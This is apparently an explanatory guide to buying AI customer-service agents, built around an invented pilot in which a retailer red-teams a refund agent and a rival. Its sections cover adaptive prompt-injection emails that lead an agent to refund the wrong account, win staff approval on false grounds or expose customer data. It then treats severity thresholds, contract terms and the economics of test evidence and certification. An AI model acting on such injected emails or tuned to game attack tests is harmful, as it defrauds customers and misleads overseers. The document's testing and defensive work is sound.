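The buyer should also measure how well its staff currently handle refunds, because the pilot might show that the buyer doesn't need the agent. One large bank in the FSB's case studies postponed a new machine-learning model for trading after tests showed it didn't consistently outperform the simpler model it was meant to replace.

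### Comparing two vendors

Suppose the buyer tries a rival's agent during the same pilot. It can't compare the two vendors' published success rates, since they come from different tests, so it runs its own test and keeps five things the same:

| Keep the same | In the invented pilot | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The four high-priority goals, with the same definitions of success | One vendor gets easier goals |
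| Attacker effort | 25 attempts per goal, with up to 40 revisions each | The attacker works harder on one agent |
| Judge | The same record checks and human reviewers, with error rates measured for each agent | The judge misses more of one agent's failures |
| Permissions | The same accounts, limits and payment tool | An agent that can't pay anyone looks secure |
| Honest requests | The same 100 requests | An agent that refuses everyone wins |

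To put the same effort into attacking both agents, the attacker has to develop new emails for each, because emails developed against one agent often fail on another. The attacker should also get the same feedback from both. If the rival's software hides its tool calls, the attacker should work only from the agents' replies in both tests.

Another problem is that human testers learn as they go. Someone who spends a week on the refund agent and then a week on the rival will test the rival with better ideas. With two testers, each can start on a different agent and swap halfway through.

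These are the invented results before any repairs:

| Result | Refund agent | Rival agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong account | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Staff approval on false grounds | 5 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Another customer's data | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Customer data sent to an outsider | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| All attacks | 7 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Honest requests completed | 92 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
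| Honest requests passed to staff | 5 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
| Honest requests wrongly refused | 3 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The rival seems more secure, at 3% against 7%, but a difference of four successful attacks could easily be due to chance. The buyer would need about 460 independent attempts per vendor, by the sample-size formula used for retests, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

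The difference in useful work is much clearer. If the buyer handles 600 refund requests a month, the rival would pass about 216 to staff and the refund agent about 30. At five minutes each, the rival would take up 15 or 16 more hours of staff time a month. Passing on so many requests may also partly explain its lower attack rate, since an agent that sends a third of honest customers to staff probably sends some attackers there too.

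Whether the buyer can fix a failure matters more here than either total. The buyer has already removed the permission that allowed both wrong refunds. The rival agent exposed another customer's address because it kept one memory for all customers, and only its vendor can change that. The buyer therefore chooses the refund agent, though a retailer with plenty of staff could reasonably choose the rival if its vendor were willing to separate the memories.

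### Why one pass mark doesn't work

A contract that only requires the agent to resist 99% of attacks would give the vendor a strong incentive to train the agent on the test, or to argue for adding goals that no attacker ever achieves. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 showed that training on known attacks can greatly improve a score without giving the same protection against new ones.

The vendor could also keep retaking the test until the agent passes. If each attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, the agent has about a 28% chance of resisting all 25 independent attempts (0.95^25). Over three tests, it has about a 62% chance of passing at least once, even if the vendor repairs nothing. The buyer should therefore combine the results of all the runs, unless the vendor made a real repair between them.

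GSA's draft protects against vendors tuning their systems to the tests better than most vendor-supplied evidence does. It would let the government run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, using its own benchmarks and without having to disclose them. It also treats those benchmarks as government data, which vendors may not use to train or improve their models. The restriction matters because even a secret test passes through the vendor's system and can end up in its logs.

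Too much secrecy would keep the vendor from fixing weaknesses, though. A reasonable compromise is for the buyer to keep unused attacks private, share successful ones with the vendor, and replace those for the next test.

The buyer can then set limits by severity instead of using one average. The FSB prefers that firms set their thresholds before they see any results, and it separates acceptable performance from results that need investigation and those that indicate a significant problem. The buyer in the example uses three similar outcomes:

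| Type of result | Accept | Accept with conditions | Don't accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity goal | No successes in 25 attempts, and a direct check confirms the main control | Some successes, but another control prevents the harm and the vendor has a repair date | Any success with nothing to prevent the harm |
| Medium-severity goal | At most 1 success in 25 | 2 to 5, with a repair date | More than 5 |
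| Low-severity goal | Any number, if the buyer records them | | |
| Honest requests | At least 90 of 100 completed | 80 to 89 | Fewer than 80 |

These cutoffs are the buyer's judgment, and another company could reasonably choose different ones. The direct check is essential for the high-severity goals because the true success rate could still be about 11% after 25 failed attacks. The false summaries fall in the middle column if the buyer's approval screen takes its facts from the order records and not from the agent.

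### What to put in the contract

A lawyer would have to turn these terms into enforceable language, but the purchasing team can agree on the substance first:

| Term | Draft in plain words |
|---|---|
| Permission to test | We or our testers may attack the agent at any time, by hand or with software, using accounts we own. You may not train on our attacks without our permission. |
| Notice of changes | You will give us 30 days' notice of a material change and let us test the new version first. Urgent security fixes can go live at once, with notice the same day. |
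| Regular results | Every three months, you will send us the attempts and successes for each goal on the current version, and all open findings. |
| Repair times | You will help us contain a high-severity failure within one day and repair it within 14. For a medium one, you have 45 days. A repair counts only after a successful retest. |
| Incident notice | You will tell us within 24 hours if you suspect that the agent paid the wrong person or exposed customer data. |
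| Suspension | We may restrict or switch off the agent at any time. We owe no fees while a high-severity failure keeps it off. |
| Liability | You will cover losses caused by your model, instructions or tools, or by a late repair, up to an agreed limit. We will cover losses caused by permissions we added. |
| Exit | We may leave without penalty if a high-severity failure stays open for 30 days. You will return our data in a usable format and delete your copies. |

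Permission to test should cover human testers as well as automated ones. GSA's draft mentions only automated assessments, so a vendor might object to a human tester who spends a week exchanging emails with the agent. The buyer's testers also need the consent of any other company whose systems they could reach.

GSA would ask vendors to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days of access to a new major version before withdrawing the old one, or 15 days for a minor version. A vendor would have to report a change that weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it, so the warning could arrive after the weaker version has gone live. If an attacker sent fifty successful emails a day, each taking the full amount allowed under a $200 limit, the losses over seven days would total $70,000.

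A notice clause that covers only new models would also miss new tools and prompts. The final FSB report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that these can change agents' capabilities. Some banks in the FSB's June case study require notice of changes by contract and also check vendors' release notes for AI features they haven't approved. The buyer can also read these notes in a few minutes a month.

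Vendors need to support their regular results and repair times with evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check whether a customer requires its vendors to provide evidence that they have fixed a problem, but it lets the customer set the deadline. The draft's 14-day deadline matches the time the first retailer's vendor took to fix the wrong-account refund.

GSA would give vendors 72 hours to report a confirmed or suspected incident and would then require daily updates. It would also require them to keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. Copying the log requirement makes sense, but 72 hours is too long for an agent that makes payments around the clock.

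Liability is probably the hardest term to negotiate, since the vendor will blame the model developer and the developer may have no contract with the buyer. GSA's draft clause handles this well by making the main contractor responsible for its suppliers' compliance. It is much less useful on who pays. It makes the contractor liable for decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract over a breach of the clause's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, which wouldn't help a retailer recover stolen refunds. No contract term removes the buyer's own obligations. The FSB points out that banks remain accountable for the results of AI they didn't build, and a retailer whose agent pays a fraudster still owes the real customer a refund.

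When a contract ends, GSA would require the vendor to provide the data in open, machine-readable formats and confirm in writing that it has deleted its copies. The FSB adds that a firm needs another supplier or a way to do the work by hand. For the buyer, this means keeping a few employees who can still process refunds without the agent.

The buyer shouldn't copy GSA's draft in full, because one provision would forbid a system from refusing to produce outputs based on the vendor's discretionary policies. Some of the refund agent's security may depend on such refusals.

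### What a small buyer can skip

A shop with five employees can't do all this. It can reasonably skip the rival comparison, the adaptive attacker and most of the questionnaire, and rely on a pooled audit, in which several customers of one vendor hire a tester together. The FSB lists pooled audits among the ways banks can oversee AI suppliers. If a good test cost $30,000, a hypothetical figure, twenty shops could share it for $1,500 each. Together they would also have more influence over the vendor's repairs than any one of them has alone.

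The pooled test covers the vendor's usual setup but not the systems each shop has connected to it. The twenty shops would have missed the fault in the buyer's order system if just one of them had let its agent edit orders. Each shop should spend an afternoon listing the agent's permissions, checking that the payment system refuses a refund above the limit, sending a few permitted attack emails to test accounts, and trying the off switch.

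The vendor may refuse to change its standard contract for such a small customer. The shop can still reduce some of the risk by paying monthly, so it can leave quickly, and by keeping the refund limit low. If the vendor won't allow any testing, the shop can use the agent only to draft replies and have a person issue the refunds.

### The decision on the refund agent

On August 10, the buyer approves the refund agent with conditions. AIUC includes conditional approval among the statuses a company should record, along with the conditions and the person accountable for them. The buyer's head of customer service signs off on these:

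- The agent can refund up to $50 per order by itself. The payment tool enforces this limit on the total for the order, so an attacker can't split a larger sum into several refunds.
- Staff must approve any change of payment details, after contacting the customer through the phone number or email address already on the account.
- The buyer retests the agent by November 9. If it misses that date, the agent goes back to proposing refunds for staff to pay.

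The FSB's June report suggested human approval or dual authorization for transactions above a certain value. According to CNA, the final version also tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. A change of payment details is a better trigger than the amount alone, because a fraudster can stay under a limit. The buyer should also monitor the approvals, as the FSB advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

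The lower limit reduces the possible loss by three-quarters if the attacker takes the full limit each time, attacks don't become more frequent, and the success rate stays the same. The yearly figures use the earlier guess of 500 attempts.

| Case | $200 limit | $50 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 successful attacks | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| 500 attempts a year, 3% successful | $3,000 | $750 |
| 500 attempts a year, 11% successful | $11,000 | $2,750 |

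The second assumption is the weakest. An attacker with 200 genuine orders could still take $10,000 in $50 refunds. The buyer therefore caps refunds without staff approval at $500 a day. If its finance team would notice the losses within five days, an attacker could take at most $2,500 before then.

The lower limit also requires staff time. Suppose 180 of the buyer's 600 monthly requests are for amounts between $50 and $200. At five minutes each and $30 an hour, this work costs $450 a month, or $1,350 over the three months before the retest. The limit saves $150 per successful attack, so it covers its cost if nine attacks succeed in that time. With about 125 attempts expected per quarter, that is a success rate of roughly 7%.

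The pilot's 25 failed attempts can't rule out a rate that high, so the $50 limit is worth keeping for now. The buyer plans to make 50 new adaptive attempts at the wrong-account refund in November. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate drops to about 6%, and the buyer can consider raising the limit back to $200. If any succeeds, the agent can only propose refunds until someone has repaired the weakness and tested the repair.

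## Whether test evidence changes buying decisions

In the invented example, the buyer used test results to choose an agent and set its refund limit. Real companies may not buy this way. Red-team results could help a vendor win a contract, shorten the buyer's security review, or convince the buyer to let an agent do more. Recent surveys and sales material offer hints about each, but none separates the effect of test evidence from everything else a buyer considers.

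### What buyers say, and what they do

Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, commissioned a survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 98% would consider controls on AI agents when renewing software contracts, but only 17% called the controls a significant requirement. Another 59% said they would be a strong positive influence, and 22% a moderate one.

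It's unclear exactly what respondents had in mind when they answered. Okta also gives the combined 76% as the share who see Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes, as a critical or strong influence on their purchases. The published results don't cover red-team evidence, so a vendor can't cite them as proof that buyers want it.

Other surveys measure concern. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* covers more than 160 security leaders, 73% of whom were "very" or "critically" concerned about agents. NeuralTrust sells agent security, and respondents can express concern without acting on it. In *The End of Human Speed Security*, by Snyk, another security vendor, 27% of leaders admitted that their organization lets vendors switch on new AI features with minimal review. The two surveys covered different people, but Snyk's figure describes behavior,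 and it suggests that many worried companies do little checking.

There is a little evidence about why companies choose one product over another, but it concerns AI tools for security teams, not agents in general. BCG, a consulting firm, reports that security chiefs prefer the leading AI labs for these tools, followed closely by established security companies. Large cloud providers and startups are much less popular, and they often win contracts because their tools are easy to integrate or fill a niche. BCG's March 2026 survey with GLG also found that 44% of security chiefs were waiting for stronger AI governance and clearer value from vendors before going further. Better test evidence might satisfy some of them, but "governance" could mean many things besides testing.

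The security chief may not have the final say either. *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO* (Heyman, 2026) advises security vendors to win over a whole buying committee. A finance director on that committee may never have heard of an adaptive attack, which gives the vendor a reason to lead with a figure like "99% blocked".

### What sellers claim

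Sellers are much more confident that evidence helps sales. ASAPP's security chief told Help Net Security that security and procurement teams need more than a vendor's word, but the announcement includes no figures on sales or review times. Coalfire's *Beyond compliance* tells software companies that a SOC 2 report on their controls speeds up sales and instantly answers 90% of a prospect's concerns. Coalfire sells these audits to the kind of companies the article addresses.

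A vendor could measure the effect itself by randomly choosing which prospects receive the full evidence file at the start and which receive only a summary, then comparing how many sign. If 20% normally sign and the full file raised this to 25%, the vendor would need about 1,090 prospects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for retests. Few agent vendors have that many large prospects in a year. The length of the security review would probably be easier to study, since it can be measured in days for every deal that reaches a review.

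The closest evidence on whether test evidence shortens supplier reviews comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies basic protection against common internet attacks. The lower level is a verified self-assessment, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders. Of the holders, 48% said they save time on security checks when a potential supplier has the basic certificate, and 59% said so for Cyber Essentials Plus.

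The gap of 11 percentage points suggests that testing adds something, but these are estimates by buyers who had already paid for the scheme. Among certificate holders, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23% of organizations that had never been in the scheme. Contract requirements also matter. A third of the contracts that holders had signed in the previous year required the certificate, and the most common main reason for getting one was that government contracts required it. A supplier that needs the certificate to win a contract would benefit from having it even if buyers drew no conclusions from it.

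Studies of actual company accounts give mixed results:

| Study | Certificate and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Podrecca (2022), in *Information security and value creation* | ISO/IEC 27001, for information security; 143 US-listed companies | Linked to higher profitability and productivity, and partly to sales |
| Dick and Casadesús (2002) | ISO 9000, for quality management; 400 certified and 400 uncertified companies | Certified companies did better, but no better after certification than before |
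| Li, Moffat and Kneller (2026), in *The economic value of accredited management systems certification* | ISO 9001, for quality management; 34,583 certified UK firms | Small, uncertain short-run effects on revenue; more resilience in later crises |

Only Podrecca studied security, and none of the three studies covered AI agents. Li and colleagues also describe an older study of US manufacturers that found large financial gains within three years of certification, so the weak short-run results aren't conclusive. They note that stronger firms are more likely to seek a certificate, so it is risky for a vendor to expect certification to bring it the same sales as successful certified competitors.

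### Why a signal has to be harder for a weak vendor

Buyers who can't judge quality have reason to distrust even good sellers, and George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars showed that this can drive good sellers out of the market. The same could happen with refund agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that a secure agent is worth $60,000 a year to a retailer and a weak one only $20,000, because of fraud. If half the agents on the market are secure and the retailer can't tell which, it should pay at most the average, $40,000. A vendor that spends $50,000 a year to provide a secure agent can't sell at that price, so it leaves the market. The retailer then offers $20,000 for one of the remaining weak agents, even though a secure one would have been worth $10,000 more than it cost to provide.

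In Michael Spence's theory of signaling, from the 1970s, a good seller can show its quality by doing something that a weak seller would find too expensive to copy. In his best-known example, employers can learn something about a candidate from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able candidates find it harder to finish.

In the refund market, a vendor gains up to $40,000 a year if buyers believe its agent is secure. The retailer learns nothing from a test that costs every vendor $5,000 to pass, because a vendor with a weak agent will pay for it too. If passing costs $5,000 for a vendor with a secure agent and $50,000 for one with a weak agent, only the vendor with the secure agent will pay to pass.

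This also changes how a buyer should read the business studies. Self-selection by strong firms makes it harder for a vendor to tell whether a certificate causes more sales, but it is useful to a buyer, because a certificate that mainly attracts well-run companies helps identify them even if it doesn't improve them.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, puts the buyer's test into a formula. If s is the signal and t means that the seller is trustworthy, the signal should raise the buyer's confidence only when:

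P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

That is, trustworthy sellers must get the mark more often than untrustworthy ones. The table applies this to three kinds of evidence about the refund agent. The pass rates are invented, and the last column assumes the buyer initially thought the agent was equally likely to be secure or weak.

| Evidence | Secure agent passes | Weak agent passes | Chance that an agent that passed is secure |
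|---|---|---|---|
| A score of at least 99% on a fixed library | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| An adaptive test by an outsider | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Unrestricted access for the buyer's testers | 75% | 5% | 94% |

A score on a library of public attacks barely affects the buyer's decision, since a weak vendor can tune its agent to those attacks. An outside tester who adapts their attacks is harder to prepare for. With unrestricted access, the buyer's testers can try any attack against their own payment tool, and the vendor can't choose which attempts to report. A vendor that offers this access unprompted also takes a risk that a weak competitor would want to avoid. A refusal is less informative, because a small vendor may have no staging copy to lend.

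An adaptive test loses most of its value if the vendor can repeat it in private. Suppose the weak vendor hires five testers, each with an independent 20% chance of passing the agent, and shows the buyer only a favorable report. The chance of getting at least one favorable report is about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If a secure vendor would test only once, the buyer's confidence after seeing a favorable report should be about 54%, down from 80%, and no higher than after a good library score.

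Vendors of AI agents could choose and time tests to their advantage, as companies that issue bonds appear to do with credit ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* presents evidence that companies tend to get ratings for new bonds from agencies biased in their favor, and that they often delay worse ratings until after the sale. Investors partly account for this by demanding higher interest. A buyer who asks a vendor for a list of past tests should therefore also ask about any scheduled for soon after signing.

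### Trust marks on websites

Edelman found that 5.4% of websites certified by TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without its seal. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, but many shoppers saw its seal as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman used automated checks for spam, unwanted software and similar problems to compare TRUSTe's members with roughly half a million popular sites. The difference remained when he looked only at complex sites, which have more ways to fail.

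TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of this finding. It said that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both accounts could be accurate, because a site can correct its privacy policy and still send its users too much email. Edelman measured what he thought users cared about, which went beyond TRUSTe's rules. He disclosed that he advised the company that supplied his data.

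BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, did better. It examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on their self-assessments, and only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy. However, 287 sites are too few to be confident that BBBOnLine's sites were better than average. Its strictness also led to a backlog and few members, and eventually to the program closing to new applicants.

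Judged by their later behavior, none of the 61 sites on TRUSTe's list in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so the reputation of reputable early members can lead users to trust worse sites that join later.

In Security & GRC Decoded's *The Trust Gap in AI*, David Meyer of AIUC says that companies certified under AIUC-1, the agent standard, have typically already invested heavily in AI security. His colleague Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC cofounder, says that preparation often takes six months and is followed by an eight-week assessment. If weak vendors need much longer to prepare, the preparation works as a signal in Spence's sense. But later applicants may be companies whose customers have started to demand the certificate, so a buyer can't assume they resemble the early ones.

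A mark can raise sales whether or not it is informative. In *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*, Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013) analyzed a randomized experiment that a large seal provider ran across 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer. Showing a seal made shoppers more likely to buy. Özpolat and Jank, in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that seals helped small retailers most and that showing more than two could reduce purchases.

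A seal may influence shoppers even if it is fake. Trust Signals' *Do Trust Badges Work?* describes a 2023 study by Baymard, a web research company, in which an invented padlock badge outperformed several real but little-known ones. This is a secondhand account on a trade blog, so it deserves some caution.

The comparison with TRUSTe partly applies to agents. The seller usually pays for the mark, the buyer can't see what the certifier saw, and the certifier earns more when more sellers renew. But a company spending $50,000 a year has more reason to investigate than someone buying a lamp, and it can demand the report behind the seal. On Security & GRC Decoded, Meyer describes an audit report of about 100 pages, including test results, that certified companies typically pass on to customers. AIUC also attacks the product directly, while TRUSTe mostly took applicants' word. Agents are worse candidates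 for a seal in one respect, since a new model can change their behavior overnight.

### When the seller pays the tester

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it.

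For half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They had an independent agency recheck a random sample of readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. All four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although Duflo and colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

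Gujarat's audits were also often priced below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. A buyer can similarly compare the price of a red-team report with the work behind it by asking how many days of skilled work it took. Twenty shops that pool their money for a test could copy much of the reform by choosing the tester themselves, paying a flat fee, and having someone else repeat a few of the attacks.

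The evidence from credit ratings is less one-sided. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied Standard & Poor's, which switched in 1974 from charging investors to charging the companies it rated. Its ratings had been lower than Moody's for the same bonds, and after the switch they rose to match. The rise could reflect bias, but *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and interprets the higher ratings as more informative. A vendor that pays its tester may similarly give the tester more access than any customer could.

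A tester paid by the buyer is not necessarily neutral either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes an experiment which found that ratings can lean toward what the paying investors want, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Similarly, if a retailer's managers have already announced the refund agent to the board, they may want a tester who will approve it.

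### Whether admitting failures helps a vendor

None of these surveys or sales accounts follows a buyer before and after a vendor disclosed a failed test, so it's hard to say how often disclosing a failure loses a sale. In theory, buyers could encourage disclosure by treating a missing result as a bad one. The vendor with the best results would publish them to avoid being grouped with the rest. The next best would then look worse for staying silent, so it would publish too, and so on.

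This breaks down when buyers can't tell whether a silent vendor has bad results or never ran the test. A vendor that reports its failures then competes against rivals that report none. For example, the refund agent's vendor might report that the agent requested a wrong payment in 20 of 25 attempts, while a rival says only that its agent is "enterprise-grade". Buyers can remove much of the advantage of silence by asking every vendor for the same test.

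Buyers may also react to a first failure report by becoming more cautious about all agents. Organizations that had held a Cyber Essentials certificate rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that never had. DSIT suggests that the holders were more aware of the risks, and some told interviewers that certification had made them aware of existing weaknesses. Organizations that are more worried may also be more likely to seek certificates, so the difference doesn't show that learning about weaknesses caused the concern.

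### Does testing deserve the trust?

ASAPP and AIUC both present testing as the best available basis for trusting an agent, and their case is strong compared with the alternatives. A security policy describes what a vendor intends, and a customer reference describes another company's experience in a year without incidents. Attacking the agent can prove either of them wrong. AIUC also reviews how the vendor configured its safeguards, which can catch a weakness that the attacks missed.

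The opposing worry is that testing becomes a formality, which Dattani himself raises on Security & GRC Decoded. He wants to avoid "another SOC two", meaning a standard that loses its substance over time. He says AIUC runs its own tests because other people's are hard to judge, though it is working on opening this up. Li and colleagues describe the same danger with quality certificates, where firms that mainly want the certificate may make only the minimum changes.

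Before it opens the evidence file, a purchasing team can write down which result would make it lower the agent's refund limit or reject the agent. If no result would, the team is collecting the report only for its records, and a cheaper report would serve the same purpose.

Others would put the effort into permissions. When Okta asked about the benefits of tighter access control, respondents ranked least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) highest. Okta sells access control, but the invented example supports the same priority. In June, the vendor's payment tool blocked every wrong payment the model requested, so the agent lost no money. A buyer that looked only at how often the model made those requests would have rejected the agent.

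The permissions argument is stronger when a buyer must choose between a better test score and a firm limit on what the agent can do. But someone still has to test whether the limit works. The buyer learned of the gap in its own account rule only because an adaptive attacker got past the rule during the pilot. Tight limits also take up staff time, so the buyer needs some basis for deciding when to loosen them.
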